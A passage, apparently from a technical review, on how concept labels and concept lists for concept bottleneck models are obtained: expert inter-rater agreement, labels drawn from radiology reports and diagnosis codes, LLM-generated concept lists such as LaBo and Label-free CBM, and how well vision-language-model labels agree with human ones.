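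| Feature | Kappa | Implied error, one specialist | Implied error, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 13% | 5% |
| Streaks | 0.45 | 16% | 7% |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 18% | 8% |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 20% | 11% |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 | 29% | 20% |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 | 39% | 34% |

For the three concepts in the skin classifier, one specialist's labels would be wrong on roughly a sixth to a fifth of lesions. That is close to the 20% of flipped labels that badly damaged the bird models, although specialists' mistakes are unlikely to be random. Having three specialists vote would roughly halve the errors but triple the price. Voting hardly helps with structureless brown areas, so a project would do better to drop or redefine that concept.

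The error rates also limit how well a test against one specialist can measure a model's accuracy. A model that detected atypical networks perfectly would match that specialist on only 82% of lesions, so a model that scored 90% would have to be reproducing some of the specialist's mistakes.

All of this assumes that each lesion has a correct label that the specialists sometimes miss. They may instead draw the line between "typical" and "atypical" in different places, in which case a vote would produce a compromise that none of them uses.

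The wording of a question also affects agreement. When Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues asked whether a lesion's structure was asymmetric, kappa was 0.49, but it fell to 0.36 when they asked whether the asymmetry was along zero, one or two axes. They recommend that checklists for non-experts contain only the structures that most dermatologists can easily identify.

Specialists also disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Dermatological changes in a prospective cohort of acutely ill, hospitalised Malawian children*, three dermatologists graded skin signs, and agreement between them ranged from a kappa of 0.05 for scaly skin to 0.46 for blisters, erosions and peeling. When each dermatologist graded pictures a second time, the kappa between the two rounds was only 0.47 to 0.58. Differences in training cannot explain this, because the same person graded both times. Having one specialist label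 a sample twice is therefore an inexpensive way to check whether a concept can be labelled consistently.

Discussing disagreements makes experts' labels a little more reliable. *Actinic keratosis metrics*, a review of ways to measure a common sun-induced skin lesion, describes an experiment in which twelve dermatologists assessed nine patients before and after a discussion. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect reliability and values near 0 mean none, ranged from −0.06 to 0.54 across the different counts before the discussion and from 0.12 to 0.66 afterwards.

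### Knee x-rays graded for another study

The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used had better-controlled labels for at least some concepts. The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people with or at risk of knee osteoarthritis over several years. Its radiologists graded each knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, the standard measure of severity.

Two radiologists read the overall grade and the narrowing of the joint space. A third helped resolve certain disagreements, such as whether a knee fell below or above grade 2. For other disagreements, the study used the more senior radiologist's reading. Only one reader assessed the remaining concepts, including bone spurs and hardened bone. *Development of a Rapid Cartilage Damage Quantification Method* reports a kappa of 0.70 to 0.88 for the study's readings of overall grade and narrowing on the outer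 side of the knee, well above the figures for skin.

The second readings did at least cover the most important concept, joint-space narrowing. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a grading model that combines narrowing, bone spurs and hardened bone. When its developers removed the evidence on narrowing, the share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to zero. Narrowing may also be easier to judge consistently. In *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (2019), a model agreed with the reference grades with a kappa of 0.91 to 0.94 for narrowing and 0.79 to 0.86 for bone spurs.

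Even labels from two readers depend on rules for settling disagreements, and those rules differ between projects. *The prevalence of and demographic factors associated with radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, a Korean survey, used two radiologists and recorded the higher grade when they differed by one grade. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the senior reader might have chosen the lower grade for the same knee.

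More seriously, radiologists read most of the concepts only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set those concepts to zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody looked. Some of the zeros are probably wrong, because the Korean survey's definition of grade 1 includes minute bone spurs.

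The missing readings also make these concepts depend on the answer, because any value above zero shows that a radiologist had already judged the person to have osteoarthritis. The concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, and their models predict severity from 0 to 3.

Rare concepts were a problem here too. Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of the 18 concepts in the data, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training x-rays did not show them and keeping them had lowered the accuracy of the final grade. They also had to round down fractional grades such as 1.4. The original study used these to record that a knee had worsened since an earlier visit, which a model could not learn from a single x-ray.

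### Six months for 300 abstracts

Labeling text also takes specialists a long time. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) reports that one domain expert needed nearly six months to label 300 biomedical abstracts. That is two or three abstracts per working day, if the expert did nothing else.

The delay was partly due to the task. SkinCon's dermatologist chose from 48 concepts, but this expert had to choose from 29,367 entries in an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts, on how the body's balance breaks down. Many of the concepts are also implicit. In a related dataset, annotators labelled a passage about melanin synthesis in the hair, skin and eyes with "generalized hypopigmentation", which the passage does not state explicitly.

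Liu and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that labelled more than 90,000 abstracts for under $150. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, splits each abstract into separate claims and proposes concepts for each claim. Software matches the proposals to the ontology. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then removes irrelevant concepts, adds missing ones and rejects abstracts with poor labels. The $150 excludes the first step, which ran on the researchers' own hardware. That step took an average of 22.8 seconds per abstract, so 90,000 abstracts would take one processor about 570 hours.

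The automatic labels are much worse than the expert's labels. Liu and colleagues compared the two on abstracts and passages that people had labelled. Precision is the share of automatic labels that match a human label, and recall is the share of human labels that the pipeline finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Concepts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
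| Abnormal human traits | 71.3% | 45.4% | 55.4% |
| Imbalances in the body's processes | 20.2% | 43.6% | 27.6% |

On the harder set, four out of five automatic labels matched no human label. Some of these were valid labels that the human annotators had missed. Liu and colleagues examined 104 apparent errors by hand and judged that the text supported 17.3% of them. More often, the language model had inferred more than the passage supported, for instance by turning a partial clue into a claim about a whole biological process.

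On the harder set, more training data did not make up for the errors in the automatic labels. With these labels, a model never exceeded an F1 of 18.5%, whether it was trained on 200 passages or 16,415. A model trained on 200 manually labelled passages reached at least 38.5%, although Liu and colleagues tested it on a smaller sample. More data helped for abnormal traits, where the automatic labels were better, with F1 rising from about 19% to 35% as the training set grew from 200 abstracts to 47,152.

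The one clear advantage of the automatic labels was coverage. The manual labels included only 2.35% of the concepts in each ontology, while the automatic labels included 69% of the concepts for abnormal traits and 54% of those for imbalances. For concepts never seen in training, models trained on more automatic labels made guesses closer to the correct concept in the ontology's tree. Both language models in the pipeline date from 2024, so current models might produce better labels for a similar price.

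### Labels from written reports

A hospital holds millions of expert judgements, because a radiologist writes a report on almost every scan. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) used such reports to train XpertXAI, a CBM for chest x-rays. A radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing the concepts for five conditions and for healthy lungs. The final list has 17 concepts, such as "nodule", "mass" and "enlarged heart", each with the phrases radiologists use for it.

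A program then searched the reports for those phrases and skipped negated ones such as "no nodule". This gave concept labels for 35,893 x-rays without anyone looking at the images again. XpertXAI shows its two highest-scoring concepts as the explanation. Rafferty and colleagues report that these match the concepts in the reports with an F1 of 0.842.

The reported F1 needs some caution because it is higher than 0.827, the average of the reported precision (0.772) and recall (0.882). F1 can never exceed the average of precision and recall, so the three numbers cannot all have been averaged across the concepts in the same way. The test also compares the model's output with phrases in a report, so if the model identifies a finding that the radiologist saw but did not mention, it counts as an error.

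Rafferty and colleagues therefore also asked a radiologist to rate the explanations for 60 x-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy. The radiologist gave the top rating to the explanations for all the healthy cases and most of the cancer cases, and criticised only some confusion between masses and nodules. These ratings are better evidence than the F1 score, but they come from one person and cover only one of the five diseases.

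Radiologists write reports to answer the question of the doctor who ordered the scan, so they leave out what seems unimportant for that patient. A radiologist looking for a collapsed lung, for example, may not mention a slightly enlarged heart that everyone already knows about, which means the omissions are not random. The program records a zero both when a report says there is no nodule and when it never mentions nodules.

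Reports also contain conclusions, and XpertXAI uses some of them as concepts. Its only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means, so an explanation that names the concept restates the diagnosis. "Infection", one of the concepts for pneumonia, is an inference that a radiologist may have drawn partly from the patient's fever or history, which the x-ray doesn't show. A model trained on that label has to rely on image features that correlate with it.

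Searching for fixed phrases misses unusual wording, which a language model may catch. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so that no patient data leaves the building. The models filled in fields such as tumour type, location and grade from radiology and pathology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. For five sets of reports, Spaanderman and colleagues could compare the best model with the agreement between human raters:

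| Reports | Best model's score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodegenerative disease (Dutch) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma (Dutch) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcoma (Czech) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (English) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (Dutch) | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Each score is an average over fields, with a measure suited to each kind of field. Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the models perform comparably to expert annotators, but the two columns measure different things. The model's score measures its agreement with the raters' final consensus, while the raters' score measures their agreement with each other before they reached one. Suppose two raters each get 85% of yes-or-no fields right, with independent errors. They would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of fields. A model that matched a correct consensus on 76% of fields would score higher than the raters,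 even though it got 24% wrong and each rater got only 15% wrong. Spaanderman and colleagues also picked the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt for each set, which slightly inflates the models' scores.

Scores varied more between kinds of report than between models of reasonable size. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, the largest models 0.78, and models specialised for medicine 0.73. Spaanderman and colleagues found that the complexity of a field and the variability of the human annotations mattered more than the model's size or the prompt. A larger model will therefore not solve the problem of a field that people interpret differently. The averages in the table could also hide low scores on such a field if the other fields are easy.

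A label can match the report it was extracted from and still not suit an image. The melanoma reports, for example, came from pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, so a label taken from one may describe something that no photograph of the skin could show.

### Diagnosis codes

Hospitals also assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each stay, mainly for record-keeping and billing. A trained coder reads the notes and picks the codes, so the notes are already labelled before any research begins. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used these codes to look for medical concepts inside 11 language models.

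Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not trust the codes as recorded, because coders often copy entries from a patient's earlier stays or add them for billing. A code for diabetes may therefore have little to do with what the current note describes. Many codes are also too specific for a language model to plausibly distinguish. The researchers kept only the primary code of each note and grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. That left 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with one label.

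They first split the model's internal activations into many separate features. For each chapter, they then averaged these features over the chapter's notes and subtracted the average over all other notes. The result is a direction that represents the chapter, much like the concept activation vectors used on the skin classifier. In every model, they found single features that separated a chapter's notes from the rest, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other.

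Keeping only the primary code removes many false labels but also drops some true ones. A patient admitted for heart failure who also has pneumonia is labelled circulatory but not respiratory. The patient's note then goes into the average for "not respiratory", which weakens the respiratory direction. The effect may be small, since fewer than one in ten of a chapter's strongest features responded to notes from the neighbouring chapter.

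The larger limitation is that billing codes record diagnoses, while a CBM needs the signs that lead to a diagnosis. "Disease of the circulatory system" could serve as a concept in a model that predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital, but it could not explain why a model diagnosed heart failure, because it only repeats part of the diagnosis. Because nobody bills for signs like the blue-whitish veil, the codes don't include them.

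## Concept lists written by language models

CUB's attributes came from a tool for birdwatchers, and two dermatologists wrote SkinCon's list. Many newer projects ask a language model for the list instead, which takes a few minutes per class and no expert time. The language model only chooses the concepts. In most of the methods below, CLIP then scores how well each concept fits each image.

LaBo and Label-free CBM, two methods from 2022 and 2023, both used GPT-3, a language model that is now long out of date. Later projects have repeated the same steps with newer models.

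### Label-free CBM

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the name of each class and asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers because GPT-3's answers vary between runs.

Five filters then shorten the list. Most of them compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes for texts or images so that similar ones point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filters delete:

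1. phrases longer than 30 characters
2. phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to the name of any class, because saying that an image shows a cat because it shows a cat explains nothing
3. phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to one already on the list
4. phrases that seem absent from the training images, because even the five images that CLIP scores highest have a low average score
5. concepts that the model fails to learn, judged by comparing its predictions with CLIP's scores on new images

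GPT-3 wrote 177 phrases for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Oikarinen and colleagues list every phrase they deleted.

| Filter | Phrases left | Examples of deleted phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Too close to a class name | 164 | "a car", "cars", "vehicle" |
| Too close to another phrase | 154 | "4 wheels", "a strong engine" |
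| Absent from the images | 147 | "a mechanic", "several seats inside", "legs" |
| Not learned | 142 | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" |

The fourth filter is only as good as CLIP. It deleted "legs", although all six kinds of animal have them.

"Four wheels" is a good concept for the class "automobile" because a person can check for it in a photograph and it separates cars from animals, though not from trucks. "Cars", "car" and "a car" only restate the class. These three had the largest weights in a model trained without the filters. In the filtered model, the largest weights were on "four wheels" and "a steering wheel".

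Some bad concepts passed all five filters. The weights for "automobile" include "a driving school", which a photograph of a car cannot show. They also include "a beetle". GPT-3 may have listed the insect as something seen around frogs, while CLIP may give the phrase a high score on photographs of a Volkswagen Beetle.

Filtering hardly changed accuracy, which was 86.3% with all five filters and 86.6% with none. The filters are meant to make explanations clearer and save computation. In the main experiments, the lists ranged from 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The final layer uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class to keep explanations short.

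The explanations also depend on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points, but the new model's explanations of the same photographs used partly different concepts and different weights.

Later papers have largely kept this method. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives GPT-4 two of the three prompts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies similar filters to chest x-rays, using a version of CLIP trained on medical images. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a later OpenAI model to write five separate lists for a dataset with 100 classes. The filters cut the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5.

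### LaBo

LaBo, the method presented in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), produces much longer lists. Its five prompts ask GPT-3 to describe what a class looks like, its appearance, its colour, its pattern and its shape. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class in about five minutes, for about $0.20. A smaller language model then splits the sentences into short phrases, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

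Software removes class names by matching text, changing "leaves of the orange dahlia" to "leaves of the flower", for example. This catches only the name itself. Two of the top three concepts for "hammer" were "great tool for pounding object" and "used to pound on surfaces", which describe a hammer's use without naming it.

The next step selects 50 phrases per class. If S is the set of all candidate phrases for a class, LaBo looks for the subset C that maximises

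F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the chosen phrases c. D(c) is higher when a phrase fits a few classes better than the rest. To calculate it, LaBo averages CLIP's score for the phrase over each class's images, then divides each average by their total to get shares p that add up to 1. Then D(c) = Σ p log p. With four classes and invented shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, D(c) is −0.94. A phrase that fits all four classes equally well gets −1.39, so LaBo favors the first phrase.

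The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate s and the closest chosen phrase, so it is low if the chosen phrases all describe the same feature. The weights α and β set the balance between the two aims. LaBo adds phrases one at a time, always taking the one that raises F most.

At 50 phrases per class, a concept list for CUB's 200 species would have 10,000 phrases, and one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have 50,000. Generating the CUB list with GPT-3 would cost about $40.

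Many of the phrases are good, such as "small white bird with a black cap", one of the top concepts for the Arctic tern. Another top concept for the tern was that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, which is true but can't be seen in a photo. For the Barberton daisy, GPT-3 gave the scientific name of the dandelion. The top concepts for "horse" in CIFAR-10 included "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which presumably came from the description of a truck. This can happen because training can connect a class to any concept on the list, even though LaBo starts with larger weights between each class and its own concepts.

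Class names can have two meanings. "Bishop of Llandaff" is a dahlia, but GPT-3 described a clergyman until Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt.

### What people made of LaBo's concepts

Yang and colleagues paid 477 Mechanical Turk workers to check concepts from 11 datasets, with three judgements per concept. They generally took 20 classes from each dataset and the five concepts with the largest weights for each class, so the workers judged the concepts a reader would be most likely to see.

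The workers saw a phrase and 12 photographs, two of which were controls, and ticked the photographs that the phrase described. For factuality, the other ten photographs showed the class for which the model used the concept, and the score was the share of those ten that workers ticked. For groundability, they were the ten photographs that CLIP ranked highest for the phrase. Workers could also mark a phrase as non-visual, nonsensical or containing unknown words, and a phrase counted as invalid if at least two of the three workers agreed.

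The table compares LaBo with a version that picks its phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates.

| Average over 11 datasets | LaBo | Random choice of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Non-visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown words | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Task accuracy, all training data | 85.7% | 85.1% |

On average, a concept described fewer than a quarter of the photographs of its own class. "Factuality" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because a true statement about where a tern breeds would score zero. Still, an explanation of an image needs concepts that the image shows.

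The phrases did worse on groundability. Workers thought that a phrase described only one or two of the ten photographs that best matched it according to CLIP. LaBo's selection step also lowered groundability by more than a third, while raising accuracy by 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the step favours specific, varied phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

The three kinds of invalid concept add up to 23%. Some of the unknown words would be familiar to a botanist or an aircraft enthusiast, so the figure partly reflects who the workers were. The judgements were also noisy. Pairs of workers agreed 70% of the time, and Yang and colleagues discarded 18% of the annotations, mostly because the worker had ticked a control photograph. Low image resolution also reduced the scores for two of the datasets.

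The whole check cost $2,100, and workers earned an average of $14.50 an hour. This paid for roughly 21,000 judgements at 10 cents each, including those on other versions of LaBo. Checking all 10,000 CUB concepts in the same way, with three judgements per concept on each of the two measures, would cost about $6,000, or 150 times as much as having GPT-3 write them.

### Incomplete and ambiguous lists

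A list can fail a reader even if every concept on it is visible and true. Write X for the input, Y for the answer and C for the true values of all the concepts on the list. The list is complete for the task if

P(Y | C, X) = P(Y | C),

so that the image adds nothing once the concepts are known, and incomplete otherwise.

Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. They attributed the error to a missing concept, although their list had more than 4,000. If two species share every concept on a list, a model can tell them apart only through leakage, and its explanation will include features that both species have.

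A missing concept can also make another one look more important than it is. Suppose smoking raises a patient's risk of returning to hospital, but the list has "substance use" instead of "smoking". The final layer will give "substance use" a positive weight, and a doctor may conclude that alcohol and other drugs raise the risk.

A concept's name is ambiguous if it fits two properties, m₁ and m₂, such that m₁(x) ≠ m₂(x) for at least one input x. A list is ambiguous if it contains such a name.

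For example, suppose the model has learned to score the concept "a beetle" highly for Volkswagen Beetles. A person correcting the model's concepts looks at a photograph of one, sees no insect and sets "a beetle" to zero. This lowers the score for "automobile", even though the person answered truthfully and the model had used the concept consistently.

### Why high accuracy does not show that a list is good

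With enough training data, the quality of the list barely affects task accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-3 write the ImageNet list, LaBo's accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 83.97% for the largest version. The list mattered much more with one training image per class, where accuracy was 43.1% with the smallest version and 51.1% with the largest.

Classifiers can be accurate even when their concepts are meaningless. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's concepts for CUB with random phrases of one to five English words. With 512 random phrases, birds were classified as accurately as with GPT-3's concepts. Accuracy was still competitive with 256 phrases but fell sharply with 64.

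The reason is that CLIP describes each image with 512 numbers, and a concept score is a weighted sum of them. Suppose there were only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two random phrases with the scores

s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂.

Half the sum of the scores is z₁, and half the difference is z₂. The final layer can therefore recover all the information in CLIP's embedding of the image, whatever the phrases mean. The same holds for 512 phrases and 512 numbers, as long as no phrase's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. This requires graded scores, because rounding them to yes or no would destroy most of this information.

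*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with random dictionary phrases and LaBo's concepts. The last column gives the results for a classifier that uses CLIP's 512 numbers directly.

| Dataset (number of concepts) | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60) | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
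| TinyImageNet (400) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Human actions (202) | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (400) | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

Meaningful concepts added only 1 to 3 points on everyday objects but 13 points on birds, so random words did much worse on birds than Yan and colleagues had found. The two studies trained their models differently, and it remains unclear how many random words are needed to match a real list on CUB.

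The table also suggests a simple way to test any list: training the same model on an equally long list of random phrases. Wang and Paschke report that LaBo's relative gain over random phrases is 25% on CUB but only 2% on CIFAR-10. A model that does almost as well with random phrases may make little use of its concepts' meanings. In one of their examples, a CBM with sensible concepts classified a photograph of a cat partly by "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

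Long lists also make predictions hard to explain, even when each concept makes sense. When Oikarinen and colleagues let the final layer use every concept, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.0% to 74.1%. But for a photograph of a toy poodle, the ten concepts that contributed most, including "a marshmallow" and "a cygnet", accounted for almost none of the model's score. The rest of the score came from 4,512 other concepts.

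Accuracy is more informative when the list is short, because a few random phrases cannot preserve all of CLIP's information. Yan and colleagues first train a small set of artificial embeddings to separate the classes, then replace each one with the closest phrase GPT-3 wrote. Their model identified 60.3% of CUB's birds with 32 phrases, compared with 64.1% with 400. But the method still chooses phrases for how well their scores predict the class, and LaBo's human evaluation showed that this can make concepts harder for people to recognise.

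Wang and Paschke keep more concepts but limit where each one is used. Their model sorts an image step by step, first into animals or vehicles and then into smaller groups, with separate concepts for each step, so it doesn't use vehicle concepts to tell a cat from a dog. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 91.6% accuracy with real concepts and only 76.5% with random phrases. It still assigned "orange streaks" to a photograph of a belted kingfisher that showed none, because dividing up the list does not correct CLIP's scores.

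### Searching for the list

Label-free CBM and LaBo fix the concept list before they train the final layer. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) argue that no fixed list can be long enough, because even "smoking status" has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit. Their method, BC-LLM, treats the list as unknown and uses data to infer which lists are plausible.

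Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data, and updates it. Nobody can write down a prior over infinitely many concepts, so BC-LLM uses a language model's suggestions in its place. To predict whether patients will return to hospital, it would work as follows:

1. The language model extracts key phrases from every record and uses the most predictive ones to write about five starting questions, such as "Does the patient currently have diabetes?"
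2. The method drops one question.
3. The language model proposes replacements, using what it already knows and a random part of the data, typically half.
4. The language model answers each proposed question for every record.
5. The method tests a proposed question against the old one on the rest of the data and decides whether to switch.

In the simplest version, the probability of switching in step 5 is

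α = min(1, P(held-out answers | new list) / P(held-out answers | old list)).

The method always switches to a new list that makes the held-out answers twice as probable, and switches 20% of the time to one that makes them a fifth as probable. Because it sometimes accepts a worse list, the search records a range of plausible lists instead of only the best one. If "has quit smoking" appears in nearly all of them, the data support it strongly. If it often alternates with "substance use", the data do not show which of the two concepts is better.

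Holding out some data lets the method reject the language model's bad proposals. If the method gave the language model all the data and treated its proposals as samples from the posterior, α would always be 1 and the method would accept even bad proposals. Feng and colleagues prove that, with the split, the search eventually spends almost all its time on the most predictive lists as the dataset grows, even if the language model's prior is poor. The proof assumes independent records and some technical conditions.

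BC-LLM addresses incompleteness directly because it can use the data to add concepts that nobody thought of at the start. It also needs relatively little computation. With five questions and five rounds, it considers 25 replacements, while earlier methods label hundreds or thousands of concepts. Full questions are less ambiguous than bare phrases, and yes-or-no answers leave less room for leakage than graded scores. When a hospital's data science team used BC-LLM to revise an existing model, clinicians found the revised model easier to interpret and act on.

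The search can only find concepts that the language model proposes at some point. It ranks them by how well the language model's answers predict the outcome, so it could still select a question that the model consistently misinterprets. A list of five questions that predicts well may also omit things a doctor needs to know.

### Naming what a network has already learned

Two papers from 2026 reverse the order and start with patterns that a trained network already uses, then look for names for them. Both find the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

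De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that a list written in advance may contain concepts that predict little, that a model cannot learn from the data, or that cannot be seen, such as "spicy". To name each feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not. Half of the second group closely resemble the first, so GPT-4.1 has to find a specific difference. They then merge features whose names are nearly identical.

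De Santis and colleagues treat each feature's name as a hypothesis, so they don't use the feature directly. They have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for each named concept and train a new concept extractor on those labels. If GPT-4.1 gives the name "striped wing" to a feature that responds to any fine texture, the extractor will learn to detect whatever GPT-4.1 labels as a striped wing. The explanation then stays close to the name, but the model may lose the information that made the feature useful. They report higher accuracy than earlier CBMs achieve with the same number of concepts per decision.

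Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, focus on keeping the list short. They train an ordinary classifier as a teacher and build the list one feature at a time. In each round, they find the inputs where the current features do worst at reproducing the teacher's outputs. They identify the parts of those inputs that influence the teacher's output but not the current model's, then add the feature that best accounts for the gap. Across eight datasets, they report accuracy close to the teacher's with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods.

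As the list grows, this procedure measures its incompleteness, the share of variation in the teacher's outputs that the list does not yet explain. This measure is relative to the teacher, so if the teacher's outputs don't depend on the blood vessels in a lesion, no round will add them to the list, however much they matter to a dermatologist.

Naming comes last, when only a few dozen features remain, so it is practical to test them thoroughly, for instance by editing an image to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, since a correctly named concept can be a bad reason for an answer. For example, a skin classifier might rely on a feature correctly named "ruler", because doctors tend to photograph suspicious lesions next to one.

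## Image labels from vision-language models compared with human labels

Once a concept list is written, a person or a model has to check every image against it. Labelling 4,800 of CUB's photographs with 112 concepts takes almost 540,000 judgements, and many projects now leave these to a VLM. Debole and colleagues measured how well VLMs do this. They gave the models the same concept lists that the human labels use, so any disagreement comes from the labelling, not the choice of concepts.

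### Three ways to label an image

CLIP takes the least computation of the options. It scores each pair of photograph and phrase by the cosine similarity between their embeddings. Each photograph and each phrase is embedded only once, so about 4,900 embeddings are enough to calculate all 540,000 scores.

The scores are graded, and a similarity of 0.25 does not by itself mean that a concept is present. To turn similarities into yes-or-no labels, Debole and colleagues fitted a curve for each concept,

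p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b)),

where s is the similarity and w and b are chosen to reproduce human labels. With invented values of w = 60 and b = −15, a similarity of 0.27 gives p = 0.77 and the label "present", while 0.23 gives p = 0.23 and the label "absent". LaBo and Label-free CBM skip this step and use the graded scores.

Grounding DINO is an object detector that accepts written phrases. Given "black wing", it draws boxes around the parts of the picture that might match and gives each box a confidence score. The concept counts as present if the confidence is high enough. The boxes let a person see which part of the picture the detector matched to "black wing". VLG-CBM, a CBM trained on these labels, uses the boxes to discard weak matches. It can also train on cut-outs of the boxed regions, which makes the extractor less dependent on the background.

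LLaVA answers questions in words, so a researcher can ask it whether an image contains a black wing. Debole and colleagues used LLaVA-Phi3, which they chose as a compromise between quality and speed. They asked a separate question about each concept in each training image, or about 3.5 million questions across their three datasets. When the reply was neither yes nor no, they prompted the model again, and if that failed too, they recorded the concept as absent.

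### Agreement with the human labels

Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the object's size, shape and colour and the colours of the floor and wall, and the task is to detect a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "bangs" and "eyeglasses". The labels in CUB, the third dataset, come from a vote of crowd workers within each species.

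| Labelling model | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which for a yes-or-no concept means averages over the two possible answers. Recall is the mean of the share of "present" labels that the model reproduces and the share of "absent" labels that it reproduces. A model that always answered "absent" would therefore have a recall of 0.5.

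On CelebA, Grounding DINO did barely better than that, and LLaVA, the best of the three, reached only 0.67. Some of the disagreement may come from concepts such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young", which two people could easily label differently.

Errors in the reference labels can't explain the low scores on Shapes3d, because the true colours come from the program that drew each picture. But these scores need a different baseline. Each picture has only one of ten floor colours, and Debole and colleagues scored CLIP separately on each group of options like this. Random guessing would be right about 13% of the time on average across the five groups. If they scored LLaVA the same way, its labels were no better than random guesses.

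Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few pictures like these in training, since a VLM that knows the colours of real objects should recognise a red floor. The names probably caused some errors too. The sizes run from "miniscule" through "slightly big" and "big" to "enormous", and a person given only this list would make many of the same mistakes, because nobody could tell "slightly big" from "big" without seeing the other sizes.

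### Hints in the set-up

CLIP's scores are inflated because the researchers fitted its cut-offs to human labels from the test images. A project that uses CLIP to avoid human labelling would not have those labels. Even with this help, CLIP's recall on CUB was only 0.58.

Each question to LLaVA began by naming the true class of the image. On CUB, LLaVA could therefore answer from what it knew about the species, without using the photograph, and still match the labels, because they also describe the species rather than the photograph. Even with this help, its recall was only 0.66. If it was right about nearly every absent concept, it found only about a third of the concepts that were present (0.66 × 2 − 1 = 0.32).

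Grounding DINO's scores on CUB are the best in the comparison, and they may also depend on a hint. Some methods ask a detector only about the concepts that belong to the image's true class and record all others as absent. It is not clear whether Debole and colleagues did this, but it would produce scores very much like theirs. Suppose a species has 20 of the 112 concepts and the detector, asked only about those 20, finds 16:

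- Precision is 16/16 = 1 for "present" and 92/96 = 0.96 for "absent", an average of 0.98.
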